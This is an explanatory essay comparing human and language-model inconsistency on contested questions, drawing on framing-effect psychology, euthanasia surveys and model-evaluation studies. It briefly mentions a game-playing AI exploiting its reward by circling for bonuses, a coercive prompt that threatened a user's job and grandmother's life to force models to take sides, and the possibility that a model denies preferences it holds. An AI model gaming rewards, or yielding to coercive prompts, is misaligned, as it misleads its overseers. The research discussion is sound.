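# Is human inconsistency a fair comparison for inconsistency in AI systems?

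## What counts as inconsistency, and what is being asked

People often change their answer to a question when someone rewords it, asks it after a different question or asks it again months later. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions in text, do the same. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied this in people for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their tests. Whether human inconsistency is a fair comparison for inconsistency in models is still disputed, especially on contested questions, meaning questions of fact or value on which informed people disagree.

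The best-known case of human inconsistency comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States faced a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. A group of 152 students chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. A second group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die", and under Program D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although its outcome is the same as A's.

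A and C are the same programme, since 200 of the 600 people live and 400 die under both. B and D are the same gamble, which also leaves 200 people alive on average (a third of 600). When people change their answer because the same facts are described in different words, this is called a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman explained this one by the starting point each wording suggests. "Saved" presents the outcomes as gains and "die" as losses, and people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Each student saw only one wording, so we can infer only a limited amount about any single person from the two percentages.

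The definition depends on the two wordings describing the same facts, and not everyone accepts that they do. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that a reader may naturally take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, A might save more than 200 people and C might kill more than 400, so a sensible person could choose the safe programme in one wording and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, put versions of the problem to professional philosophers and other academics, and gave two reasons to doubt Mandel's explanation. First, each participant also answered a second, very similar problem with the opposite wording. If the wordings differed in meaning, they should have affected choices as much in the second problem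 as in the first, but choices in the second were closer to an even split. Second, the researchers found no sign of a smaller effect among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing, and who presumably knew that the numbers were meant exactly. These are fair points, but a first answer can influence a second for reasons unrelated to how people read numbers, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that some other reading makes the pattern rational.

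### Kinds of inconsistency

A person or model is inconsistent when their answers cannot all be right, or change without a relevant reason. Framing effects are one of several quite different kinds of inconsistency. Euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, is a convenient example because researchers have asked both people and models about it.

The most obvious kind of inconsistency is contradiction. For example, someone might say that euthanasia is always wrong and, a few minutes later, that it is right for a dying patient in great pain. No further facts about the speaker could make both statements true.

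Change under paraphrase is harder to spot, because people don't normally hear both versions of a question. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, give the example of answering yes to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and no to "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to both. They also compare answers to the same question across languages, and across multiple-choice and open-ended formats. These are looser tests of the same idea, because the question's form changes and its content should not, but translation is imperfect and we should expect some noise.

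An order effect is a change in someone's answer caused by the order of the questions or options. For example, a person who would oppose euthanasia for the chronically ill if asked about them first may accept it after rejecting euthanasia for people who are merely tired of life. In *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern across groups of Norwegians who received the questions in different orders. They suggest that rejecting an extreme proposal lets people accept a milder one and still see their own position as nuanced.

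Answers also change over time. A patient might accept euthanasia in spring and oppose it in winter. Test-retest stability means giving the same answer when asked the same question again later. For *Stability of Attitudes Regarding Physician-Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (1999), Wolfe, Fairclough and colleagues interviewed 593 American cancer patients, cancer doctors and members of the public twice, 6 to 12 months apart, about four imagined patients with terminal cancer. Between 69.2% and 94.8% gave stable answers, depending on the group and the case. These figures depend on the definition of instability. Wolfe and colleagues counted any change of one point or more on a five-point scale, so a person who went from "yes" to "probably yes" would count as unstable without having contradicted anything.

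The loosest kind of inconsistency is topic inconsistency, where someone's answers to related questions don't fit together. For example, someone might call euthanasia morally acceptable but oppose every law that would permit it, and be unable to give a reason for the difference. Moore and colleagues expect less topic consistency than paraphrase consistency, because related questions are still different questions.

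Inconsistency also comes in degrees, which Moore and colleagues measure with a score. For each version of a question, they take the probability that a model gives to each stance, "supports" or "opposes". They then find the set of probabilities that is closest, on average, to those for all the versions, and measure how far the versions are from it. The score is 0 if every version draws the same response. With two possible stances, the maximum is about 0.46, when the model switches between certain support and certain opposition. The score alone cannot distinguish a model whose responses vary slightly with every wording from one that gives the same response to most wordings and the opposite response to a few, and those might call for different conclusions.

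### Disagreement, and differences that matter

Disagreement is different people giving different answers to the same question. It does not make any of them inconsistent, since each might give the same answer for life. Disagreement is common on euthanasia and related practices. In a spring 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of Americans call doctor-assisted death morally acceptable, 35% call it morally wrong and 29% say it is not a moral issue.

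A population's answers can also stay steady while individuals change theirs. In the study by Wolfe and colleagues, 70.9% of the cancer patients said it was acceptable for a doctor to prescribe a lethal overdose for a dying patient in unremitting pain, and the figure was the same months later. The match is partly luck, because the first percentage includes some patients who died or dropped out before the second interview. Yet among patients and members of the public taken together, about one in five gave unstable answers on that case. A poll repeated on fresh samples would have missed this movement, so researchers have to follow individuals to find inconsistency.

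A person can also change her answer without being inconsistent. She may oppose euthanasia when asked about morality but not when asked about the law, because she thinks it is wrong but that the state should leave the decision to the patient. Many people seem to hold similar views. In one Gallup poll, 58% of Americans supported doctor-assisted suicide, while 49% called it morally acceptable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 9% of them supported the practice without calling it morally acceptable.

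Survey questions that look like rewordings often contain differences of this sort. Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should let doctors end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and the family request it, and 72% said yes. It has also asked whether doctors should be allowed to "assist the patient to commit suicide" when the patient is incurable and in severe pain. Besides adding the word "suicide", the second question mentions severe pain, leaves out the family, and suggests that the patient performs the final act. Someone who thinks that a doctor may supply a lethal drug but must never inject it could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

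The Norwegian experiment had the same difficulty. One version of its questionnaire named the practices in blunt terms, and the other described a suffering patient. Magelssen and colleagues rejected the objection that mentioning pain changes the substance of the question, arguing that most respondents will think of a dying patient in great pain anyway, since that is the standard case. That seems right for the two questions about terminal illness. It is less convincing for the question about chronic disease, where one version specified great suffering that doctors could not sufficiently relieve and the other specified only an incurable disease. The gap between answers to the two versions was widest on that question.

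So a test of inconsistency needs some view about which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman offer a workable one, describing biasing factors as those their participants would not endorse as legitimate on reflection. Hardly anyone who saw both versions of the disease problem would defend choosing A and rejecting C on the ground that one description used the word "saved", though many people would defend the distinction between morality and law.

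Changes over time are the hardest to classify this way, because people learn things as the months pass. The direction of change gives a clue, since random wavering should move about as many people one way as the other. That is roughly what happened among the cancer patients in the study by Wolfe and colleagues, but the cancer doctors moved mostly towards opposition in every case put to them. The doctors' shift looks more like a response to something, perhaps an argument or an experience, though the interviews did not establish what.

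### Why a model can answer one prompt in two ways

An AI model can give different answers even to an identical question because of how it generates text. It writes its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software that runs it normally draws one at random, in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose a model must answer yes or no on whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. If a user asks in two separate conversations, the answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, although neither the model nor the question has changed. A new conversation also normally starts without the text of the last one, so the model has no earlier answer to match unless the product has a memory feature. In longer replies the first few draws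 matter a good deal, because each later word depends on the words before it. A reply that happens to open with "no" will usually go on to argue for no. An operator can set the software to always choose the most likely word, which removes most of the variation but also hides from the user that "no" had a probability of 0.3.

A model's "answer" could therefore mean either the word on the screen or the probabilities from which the software drew that word. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities for multiple-choice questions. They had only the choices of their human participants, so they counted someone who leaned 60 to 40 in favour of euthanasia as simply in favour.

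### Two questions and four positions

Asking whether human inconsistency is a fair comparison combines two questions. One, about interpretation, is what inconsistency shows about the person or system that gave the answers. The other, about standards, is how much inconsistency is acceptable.

Moore and colleagues assume that having a value requires consistency. If a model supports euthanasia in one wording and opposes it in the next, then by this standard it has no settled value concerning euthanasia for a survey to find. Applied strictly, the standard would imply that many people lack values too. Magelssen and colleagues, writing only about people, describe two ways to interpret framing effects. Large effects may mean that attitudes are shallow and poorly informed, in which case it is fair to ask whether those attitudes should carry political weight. Or they may mean that people are sensitive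 to arguments and context, which is useful in a democracy. There is therefore no agreed interpretation of human inconsistency to apply to models.

The question about standards requires some account of what is wrong with inconsistency, and the evidence from 1981 is mixed. In another of their problems, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices: one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them picked the better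 one. In this case, failing to consider the two choices together leaves people worse off, and everyone can see which choices should change.

The disease problem is different because someone who discovers that she prefers A to B and D to C can tell that something is wrong, but nothing in the problem tells her which preference to give up. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a traveller who finds that two mountain peaks seem to change in relative height as he moves. He can infer that one of his impressions is mistaken, and the mountains do have true heights, but there may be no true preference underlying the ones she expressed. A coherence norm requires someone's beliefs or preferences to fit together, whatever their content. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that such a norm was either achievable or sufficient as a test of rationality. They also allowed that acting on the most readily available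 description of a problem can be reasonable, given the effort of looking for others. Moore and colleagues add that the acceptable amount of inconsistency in a model may depend on its task. For instance, a model that simulates a whole population of users ought to vary its answers.

Answering one question does not settle the other. A hospital might accept that a pharmacist and a dispensing machine make errors for different reasons and still require the same error rate from both.

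People take roughly four positions on the comparison. Some would judge people and machines by one standard, so that changing an answer is as much a fault in a model as in a person. Others hold that inconsistency means something different in a machine, because a model's answers need not change for the same reasons a person's do. A third group thinks machines should meet a stricter standard than people, whatever their inconsistency reveals about them. And some think consistency is the wrong test for contested questions, since an answerer can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong or one-sided. Some of these views are compatible. For example, someone who thinks a model's changes of answer reveal little about it can still want fewer of them.

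## The case for judging people and machines by one standard

The simplest defence of a model that changes its answers is that people change theirs too. This is an argument from parity, and it has four steps:

1. People change their answers to contested questions when someone rewords or reorders the questions in ways that should not matter.
2. We do not conclude that these people have no views, or that their advice is worthless.
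3. No relevant difference between people and models makes the same behaviour mean more in a model.
4. So we should not conclude from a model's changes of answer that it has no views, or that its advice is worthless.

The disease problem makes the opening premise plausible, but we tolerate inconsistency in people only up to a point. We forgive a friend who accepts euthanasia in one conversation and hesitates in the next, but we would stop consulting a doctor who reversed her recommendation whenever a patient rephrased the question. The argument therefore works only if models are about as inconsistent as people. In at least one comparison, Moore and colleagues found that large models roughly matched human participants in consistency.

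The conclusion also joins the claim that a model has no settled views to the claim that its advice is poor, but the first can be true without the second. A barrister who will argue either side of a case on request can give useful advice without revealing her own view, and perhaps without having one. Similarly, evidence that a model has no settled view on euthanasia would not show that its arguments about euthanasia are bad.

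### What a wrong answer shows

Most of the scholarly work behind the parity argument concerns abilities, such as recognising a picture or following grammar. A system can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because something else prevented it from using the ability. Psychologists and linguists call the ability itself competence and its use on a particular occasion performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to apply this distinction to machines, as they already do to infants and animals. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and probably drop toys because they have poor control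 of their hands.

Firestone calls a test "species-fair" if it allows for the different constraints on people and machines. His main examples are programs that label images, some of which confidently gave the label "crossword puzzle" to a pattern of black, white and grey bars that looks meaningless to people. But the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and had no way to indicate that the picture merely resembled a crossword. Zhou and Firestone put people under the same constraint by asking them to choose between the program's label and one or more random alternatives for such pictures. People chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. This explains some of the strangeness of the labels, though people could beat chance and still often disagree with the program.

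Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. Firestone's machine example is a set of image programs that could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best program was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this difference as real because neither a restricted list of answers nor poor eyesight could explain the failure.

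Some tests have also been unfair to language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man who owns the shops lost are here", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". Lakretz and colleagues had found that people handled the hardest of these sentences better than models did. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had been given.

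Millière and Rathkopf call the underlying mistake auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability, when some side demand of the test may be responsible. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank, who tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Answering questions about grammar is a different ability from tracking it. Researchers who study people watch for both failure despite competence and success without competence, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that with models, researchers almost always look only for the second.

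We should be careful about applying the distinction between competence and performance to contested questions. Grammar has right answers, and Hu and Frank had a second measure on which the models did well. On euthanasia, competence would presumably mean having a settled view, and the second measure would have to stay steady while the model's answers changed. Until someone finds such a measure, the distinction is a reason to withhold judgement about whether the model has a view, but not a reason to credit it with one.

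It is also less clear what counts as a side demand. A speaker can follow grammar without being able to discuss it, but recognising a question in slightly different words seems to be part of having a view on it. If a woman's opinion of euthanasia depended on whether someone asked "Do you think that" or "In your view", it would be odd to say that the wording had only hidden her opinion. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Everyday paraphrases are appropriate conditions, so answers that change under paraphrase are harder to excuse than a failure to follow nested clauses. They are equally hard to excuse in people, so this does not weaken the parity argument.

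### Comparing models with real people

Some criticism of machines assumes that humans perform better than they do. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, the habit of defining an ability in human terms and then exaggerating how well humans exercise it. He takes the idea from research on animals, where experimenters have compared children sitting in a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger behind Plexiglas. Researchers who imagine that human intelligence doesn't depend on a supportive setting may not notice that only the children had one.

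Buckner applies the parity argument to a different fault in one of his AI examples, a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to score more by turning in tight circles and collecting bonuses than by finishing the race, and critics took this as a sign that it didn't understand the task. Buckner compares it with people playing *Fallout 4*, some of whom spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because each one earned a little experience. We say that the designers got the rewards wrong and the players were good at spotting it, not that the players misunderstood the game. Buckner thinks the program deserves the same explanation.

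His evidence on choice blindness bears more directly on inconsistency. In these experiments, people choose between options, and the experimenter then distracts them and gives them the one they turned down. When asked to explain their choice, most people readily give reasons for the option they received, often without noticing the switch. If a model defended whichever answer it was told it had given, we might well say that it had no view at all, but the experiments show that people sometimes do much the same.

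Buckner limits his argument mainly to programs that recognise images or play games, and deliberately leaves language aside. He aims to remove bad reasons for thinking that machines differ from people, and says explicitly that he is not trying to establish a deep similarity. He also allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, though others have disputed this in the case of transparency.

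Miessler (2025) makes a popular, less careful version of the argument in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*. He is replying to the complaint that a model's output varies from one request to the next. He says the results would also vary massively if you asked a hundred security experts how to assess a system's security, or had one expert assess the same system ten times over a few months.

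But the hundred experts only disagree with each other, whereas the single expert is inconsistent. Suppose that 60 of them always recommend one method and 40 always recommend another. Two experts picked at random will disagree about 48% of the time, but a client who stays with one expert will always get the same recommendation. If instead a single expert chooses afresh each time, with a 60% chance of the first method, two of her assessments will also differ 48% of the time, and her client has no way to avoid it. A client whose experts disagree can ask why and decide whose reasons are better, while the single expert's client may find that there is no reason for the difference. One model that answers the same question in two ways is like the single expert, and the hundred experts should be compared with a hundred different models.

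Miessler's case of the single expert is the right comparison, but he has no data for it. He claims that experts rarely agree even with themselves over any significant span of time. That seems too strong for views on assisted dying, since most of the people Wolfe and colleagues interviewed twice gave stable answers. Security assessments may be less stable because they involve many more separate judgements, but someone would have to measure this. Miessler's other examples are mostly lapses of memory. Forgetting some of your favourite restaurants when you list them a second time is a milder failing than recommending a restaurant on Monday and warning against it on Wednesday.

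He also says that nobody thinks less of people for this sort of variation. That is true of restaurant lists, but a company that paid for ten assessments of an unchanged system and got ten different verdicts would probably be dissatisfied.

### Selective trust in what models say

Another argument for equal treatment starts from an inconsistency in how people respond to models. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whose word we weigh and argue with, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. In ordinary conversation, people treat a model as an informant. They tell it that it is wrong, accept its corrections and get frustrated when it contradicts itself. Yet if it says it finds a problem interesting, they typically dismiss the remark as a product of its training. Petruzella points out that the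 model also learned about the Battle of Hastings from human text, and nobody dismisses its statements about the battle for that reason. People also tend to accept a model's denial that it has feelings, although training could have produced the denial as easily as the claim.

The evidence for these habits is informal, as Petruzella admits, and consists mostly of introspection and the way companies design their products. There is also an obvious reason for the difference in treatment, which is that a user can look up the date of a battle but cannot check whether a model is interested in anything. Petruzella grants that this may justify some difference, but notes that we accept other people's reports of pain without an external check. (One could answer that we know other people to be built like ourselves. Petruzella takes this seriously, and asks which features of a person are supposed to matter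 and whether a machine could have them.)

Consistency alone does not tell us which way to change. We could treat all of a model's output as data to verify, or we could give its statements about itself the same hearing as its other statements. Petruzella wants the hearing but does not promise belief, and says that confidence in a model's reports about itself should fall if they varied arbitrarily with minor changes to the prompt. So even an advocate of equal treatment counts this kind of inconsistency as evidence against the speaker. (Petruzella developed the paper in extended dialogue with Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and discloses this in a footnote.)

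A model's statement "I believe euthanasia is wrong" is partly a report about the model, and a user cannot check that part. But she can assess the reasons given for it, just as she would if a person had offered them. She can find the advice helpful and remain undecided about whether the model holds any such belief.

### Whether a shared fault is an excuse

If changing an answer because of the wording is a fault, it remains a fault in a model however many people share it, just as a driver stopped for speeding is not excused because other drivers speed too. People can also be an easy standard to meet. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, cites a study in which evaluators rated replies to medical questions from an online forum. They judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies to be good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins thinks such results often show how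 poorly the people did more than how well the machine did. A patient wants to know whether the advice is good, and learning that it is as good as a doctor's forum post only partly answers that.

This objection succeeds against Miessler's slogan, because we may criticise a model for a fault that we have been too slow to criticise in people. It does not refute the parity argument set out above, which is about inference. If changing an answer does not show that a person has no views, then it does not by itself show that a model has none, whether or not the change is a fault. The objection also challenges how researchers describe bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts "holding models to standards that humans would not meet either" as a form of anthropocentric bias. Applying such a standard to models without mentioning people may well be biased, but the standard itself could still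 be right, just as zero infections is the correct target for hospitals even though none has a perfect record.

The defender of parity can also reply that treating people and machines equally could mean being stricter with people rather than lenient with both. A hospital that rejects a model's recommendation because it changed under rewording could put reworded cases to its own ethics committee, and give less weight to any recommendation that changed. A newspaper could decline to report that the public supports assisted dying until a poll with a second wording had produced the same result. Buckner's image of the unflattering mirror fits this reply, because a fair comparison may lower our opinion of people without changing our opinion of machines.

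Parity therefore requires the same standard for people and machines but doesn't settle how strict it should be. Few of us would accept a standard so strict that many people turn out to have no values, which is the main reason the parity argument usually leads to leniency towards machines. A more moderate option is to give more weight to an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded, whoever gave it. This seems sensible for judging advice, but it leaves open whether the same amount of inconsistency means the same thing in a model as in a person.

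### Whether there is a relevant difference

Judging people and machines by one standard assumes that they do not differ in any relevant way, and the scholars who call for fair tests do not take this for granted. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists can draw conclusions from experiments on people only because they already know a lot about how people typically work. There is no prior reason to think that the same background assumptions hold for models. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* raises the same problem with exams. A medical licensing exam may be a reasonable test of a person, but a model might pass it through memorisation or shortcuts that the examiners never had to consider.

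When a friend wavers about euthanasia, we still think she has a view, partly because we know other things about her. We may know how she voted, what she has told her doctor about her own care, and which objections make her angry. With a model, we often have little besides its answers. So even if we treat both fairly, the same wavering could be weak evidence that the friend has no view and much stronger evidence that the model has none.

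A different mechanism does not by itself show that a model lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it reaches its answers in an unhuman way. They argue that a model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, while a model that looked up memorised sums would not be, since it would fail on new ones. They judge competence by how far the ability generalises. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research on models, but not as a condition that models must meet, so their view only partly supports a single human standard.

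Applied to euthanasia, their test would check whether a model that opposes it in one wording also opposes it in unfamiliar cases and under new arguments, and whether anything inside the model explains the pattern. Until researchers run those experiments, the parity argument relies on nobody having demonstrated a relevant difference, which is weaker than having shown that there is none. Firestone's image programs show why the experiments are needed. The programs called a pattern of bars a crossword and failed to recognize that two shapes matched. Both errors looked like signs that the programs processed images very differently from people. Only separate tests showed that a restricted list of answers helped to explain the first error but could not explain the second.

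## The case that inconsistency means something different in a machine

We assume that a friend who wavers about euthanasia has views about it. Some researchers doubt that we can assume this of a model. A model has learned to produce many answers to questions about euthanasia, each natural for some speaker in some context, and a change in the prompt may simply bring out another of them. If so, the model has no single view for its answers to depart from, and its wavering means something different from a friend's. That would be the relevant difference the parity argument has to rule out.

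People who take this position can accept that humans are very inconsistent. Their case depends less on how often answers change than on what makes them change and whether the answers otherwise fit together. In the disease problem, "saved" and "die" at least describe real features of the outcome, while a letter printed beside an option has nothing to do with it. An answer determined by the letter probably isn't based on a view about the outcome.

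### Answers that follow the label

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), which builds on the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Kazuhiro Takemoto had put such dilemmas to language models and concluded that most shared some human preferences, such as sparing people over pets. Oh and Demberg repeated his experiment with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and got almost identical results. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

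A model that always picks (B) should show no moral preferences, and this led Oh and Demberg to find a flaw in the original scenarios. Choosing "Case 1" spared the larger group about three times as often as the smaller one, so a habit of picking "Case 1" looked like a preference for saving more lives.

The researchers rebuilt the scenarios to remove the imbalance and gave them to four models in 16 formats: eight versions of the prompt, each with two kinds of label. Some versions swapped the options, and others changed only the punctuation or asked "Can you respond with one word only?" instead of giving the instruction. Just replacing the "Case" labels with letters changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other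 models did so for almost none. Some of these changes will have come from the software's random draws rather than the format.

To check whether the models had misunderstood the task, Oh and Demberg wrote easy cases in which the car could either kill some pedestrians or spare them. Averaged over the formats, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. Oh and Demberg concluded that the larger models could follow the task but failed at moral reasoning.

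Their own figures suggest a milder reading for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. In dilemmas where the two groups differed in only one respect, they counted an answer as unstable unless it was the same under three prompts. Random guessing would make 75% of answers unstable. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were unstable in 16% of choices between people and pets, but in 70% of choices between men and women. Many people think that sex should not determine whom a car hits, and someone with that view who had to answer anyway might well pick whichever option came first. So some of this instability is what we would expect from a model with a firm preference about pets and none about sex. This explanation does not fit Llama 2 7B, whose answers were unstable in 88% of choices between people and pets. Oh and Demberg also say that such small changes would not substantially affect people's values, but they did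 not test the reformatted dilemmas on people.

An earlier study found that models often took a side only when forced to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral answer. When the prompt listed the options without insisting on one, even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers at all. In 95 of the 100 unusable replies that the researchers read, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then added more forceful instructions, one of which warned that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Several models then chose an option, though the two versions of GPT-4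 hardly ever did.

For the two most compliant models, they also reworded the opening question in ten ways. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The researchers had switched off the random draws, so the wording must have caused the changes. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's political map under every wording, but each moved further within it than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the models could answer in their own words, without a list of options, their answers changed again. If a model takes a side only under orders, then the side it takes is weak evidence of a view. (The same is true of a person who ticks a box because the questionnaire has no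 "don't know".)

### Whether newer models still do this

All of these models are now old. Many 2026 models can either answer directly or reason at length first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separately estimates how far a model leans towards a particular label, position or verdict. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a label bias of −0.32 (uncertainty interval −0.46 to −0.20), where zero means no bias. With maximum reasoning, the estimate was 0.02 and the interval included zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed no clear label bias in either mode, though without reasoning it leaned slightly towards one verdict and one position. The effect that Oh and Demberg found has therefore not disappeared, but it seems to occur mostly when models answer without reasoning first.

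In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit, surface edits had little effect on whom the models blamed. Telling the story from a different point of view had a larger effect, as did changing the structure of the prompt, for instance by asking for the verdict before the explanation. The order of verdict and explanation can't add information about the people involved, though a new point of view might. Most of the instability arose in borderline cases, where we would expect people to waver too.

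Reasoning may remove a model's preference for a letter while leaving its moral judgement about as sensitive to context as before. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models with reasoning switched off, and in a separate check, switching it on made only marginal differences. The position also cannot rest on the size of these effects, because *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether order and wording shift moral judgements more in models than in people.

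### Whether a model's preferences form one set

A model could be sensitive to labels and still have settled preferences, if the labels affected its choice only when it had little preference between the options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that models increasingly have settled preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them to a model in pairs. They asked which it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

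They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x's average is one point higher than y's and both variances are one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The last step was to see whether the utilities also predicted choices that had played no part in calculating them.

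They predicted these choices better in larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, which is some evidence that the ranking is not just something researchers have imposed on the answers.

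Mazeika and colleagues also have an explanation for order effects. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. The researchers infer that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such answers as ties made the utilities fit much better in a wide range of models. This explains the example well and supports the milder reading of the car dilemmas. But it covers only close calls, and Llama 2 7B followed the label even when one option spared people and the other spared pets.

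GPT-4o's overall ranking also hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues changed the labels, the language or the phrasing. This need not contradict Oh and Demberg, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues averaged each choice over both orders of the options and then correlated whole rankings. A ranking of hundreds of outcomes can stay much the same while many choices between closely ranked outcomes flip.

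*Utility Engineering* claimed that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to the method behind that claim in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that required it to favour one side. As in the earlier study, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, the model chose it in every comparison.

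Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely created the preference. But Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly, and training could have taught it to give the respectable answer. A person can sincerely say that all lives matter equally and still give far more to victims in her own country. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4o has one set of preferences. Answering "no preference" is compatible with a slight leaning that appears only when the model must choose, but not with an exchange rate of ten lives to one.

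In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' average answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the average answers of 15 countries. We therefore cannot tell which country a model resembles by testing it in a single format. But the comparison does not show that models are less consistent than individual people, because averaging over a country removes most of the variation between its citizens.

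The most demanding test is from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab. If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer an improved version of A to B, and a model that does not has cyclic preferences. The researchers took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-rung ladder. The lab's slides on the study include an example about a human who is happy for ten minutes, with rungs that range from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than the person has ever known. After checking that the rungs were in a sensible order, the researchers kept 100 ladders.

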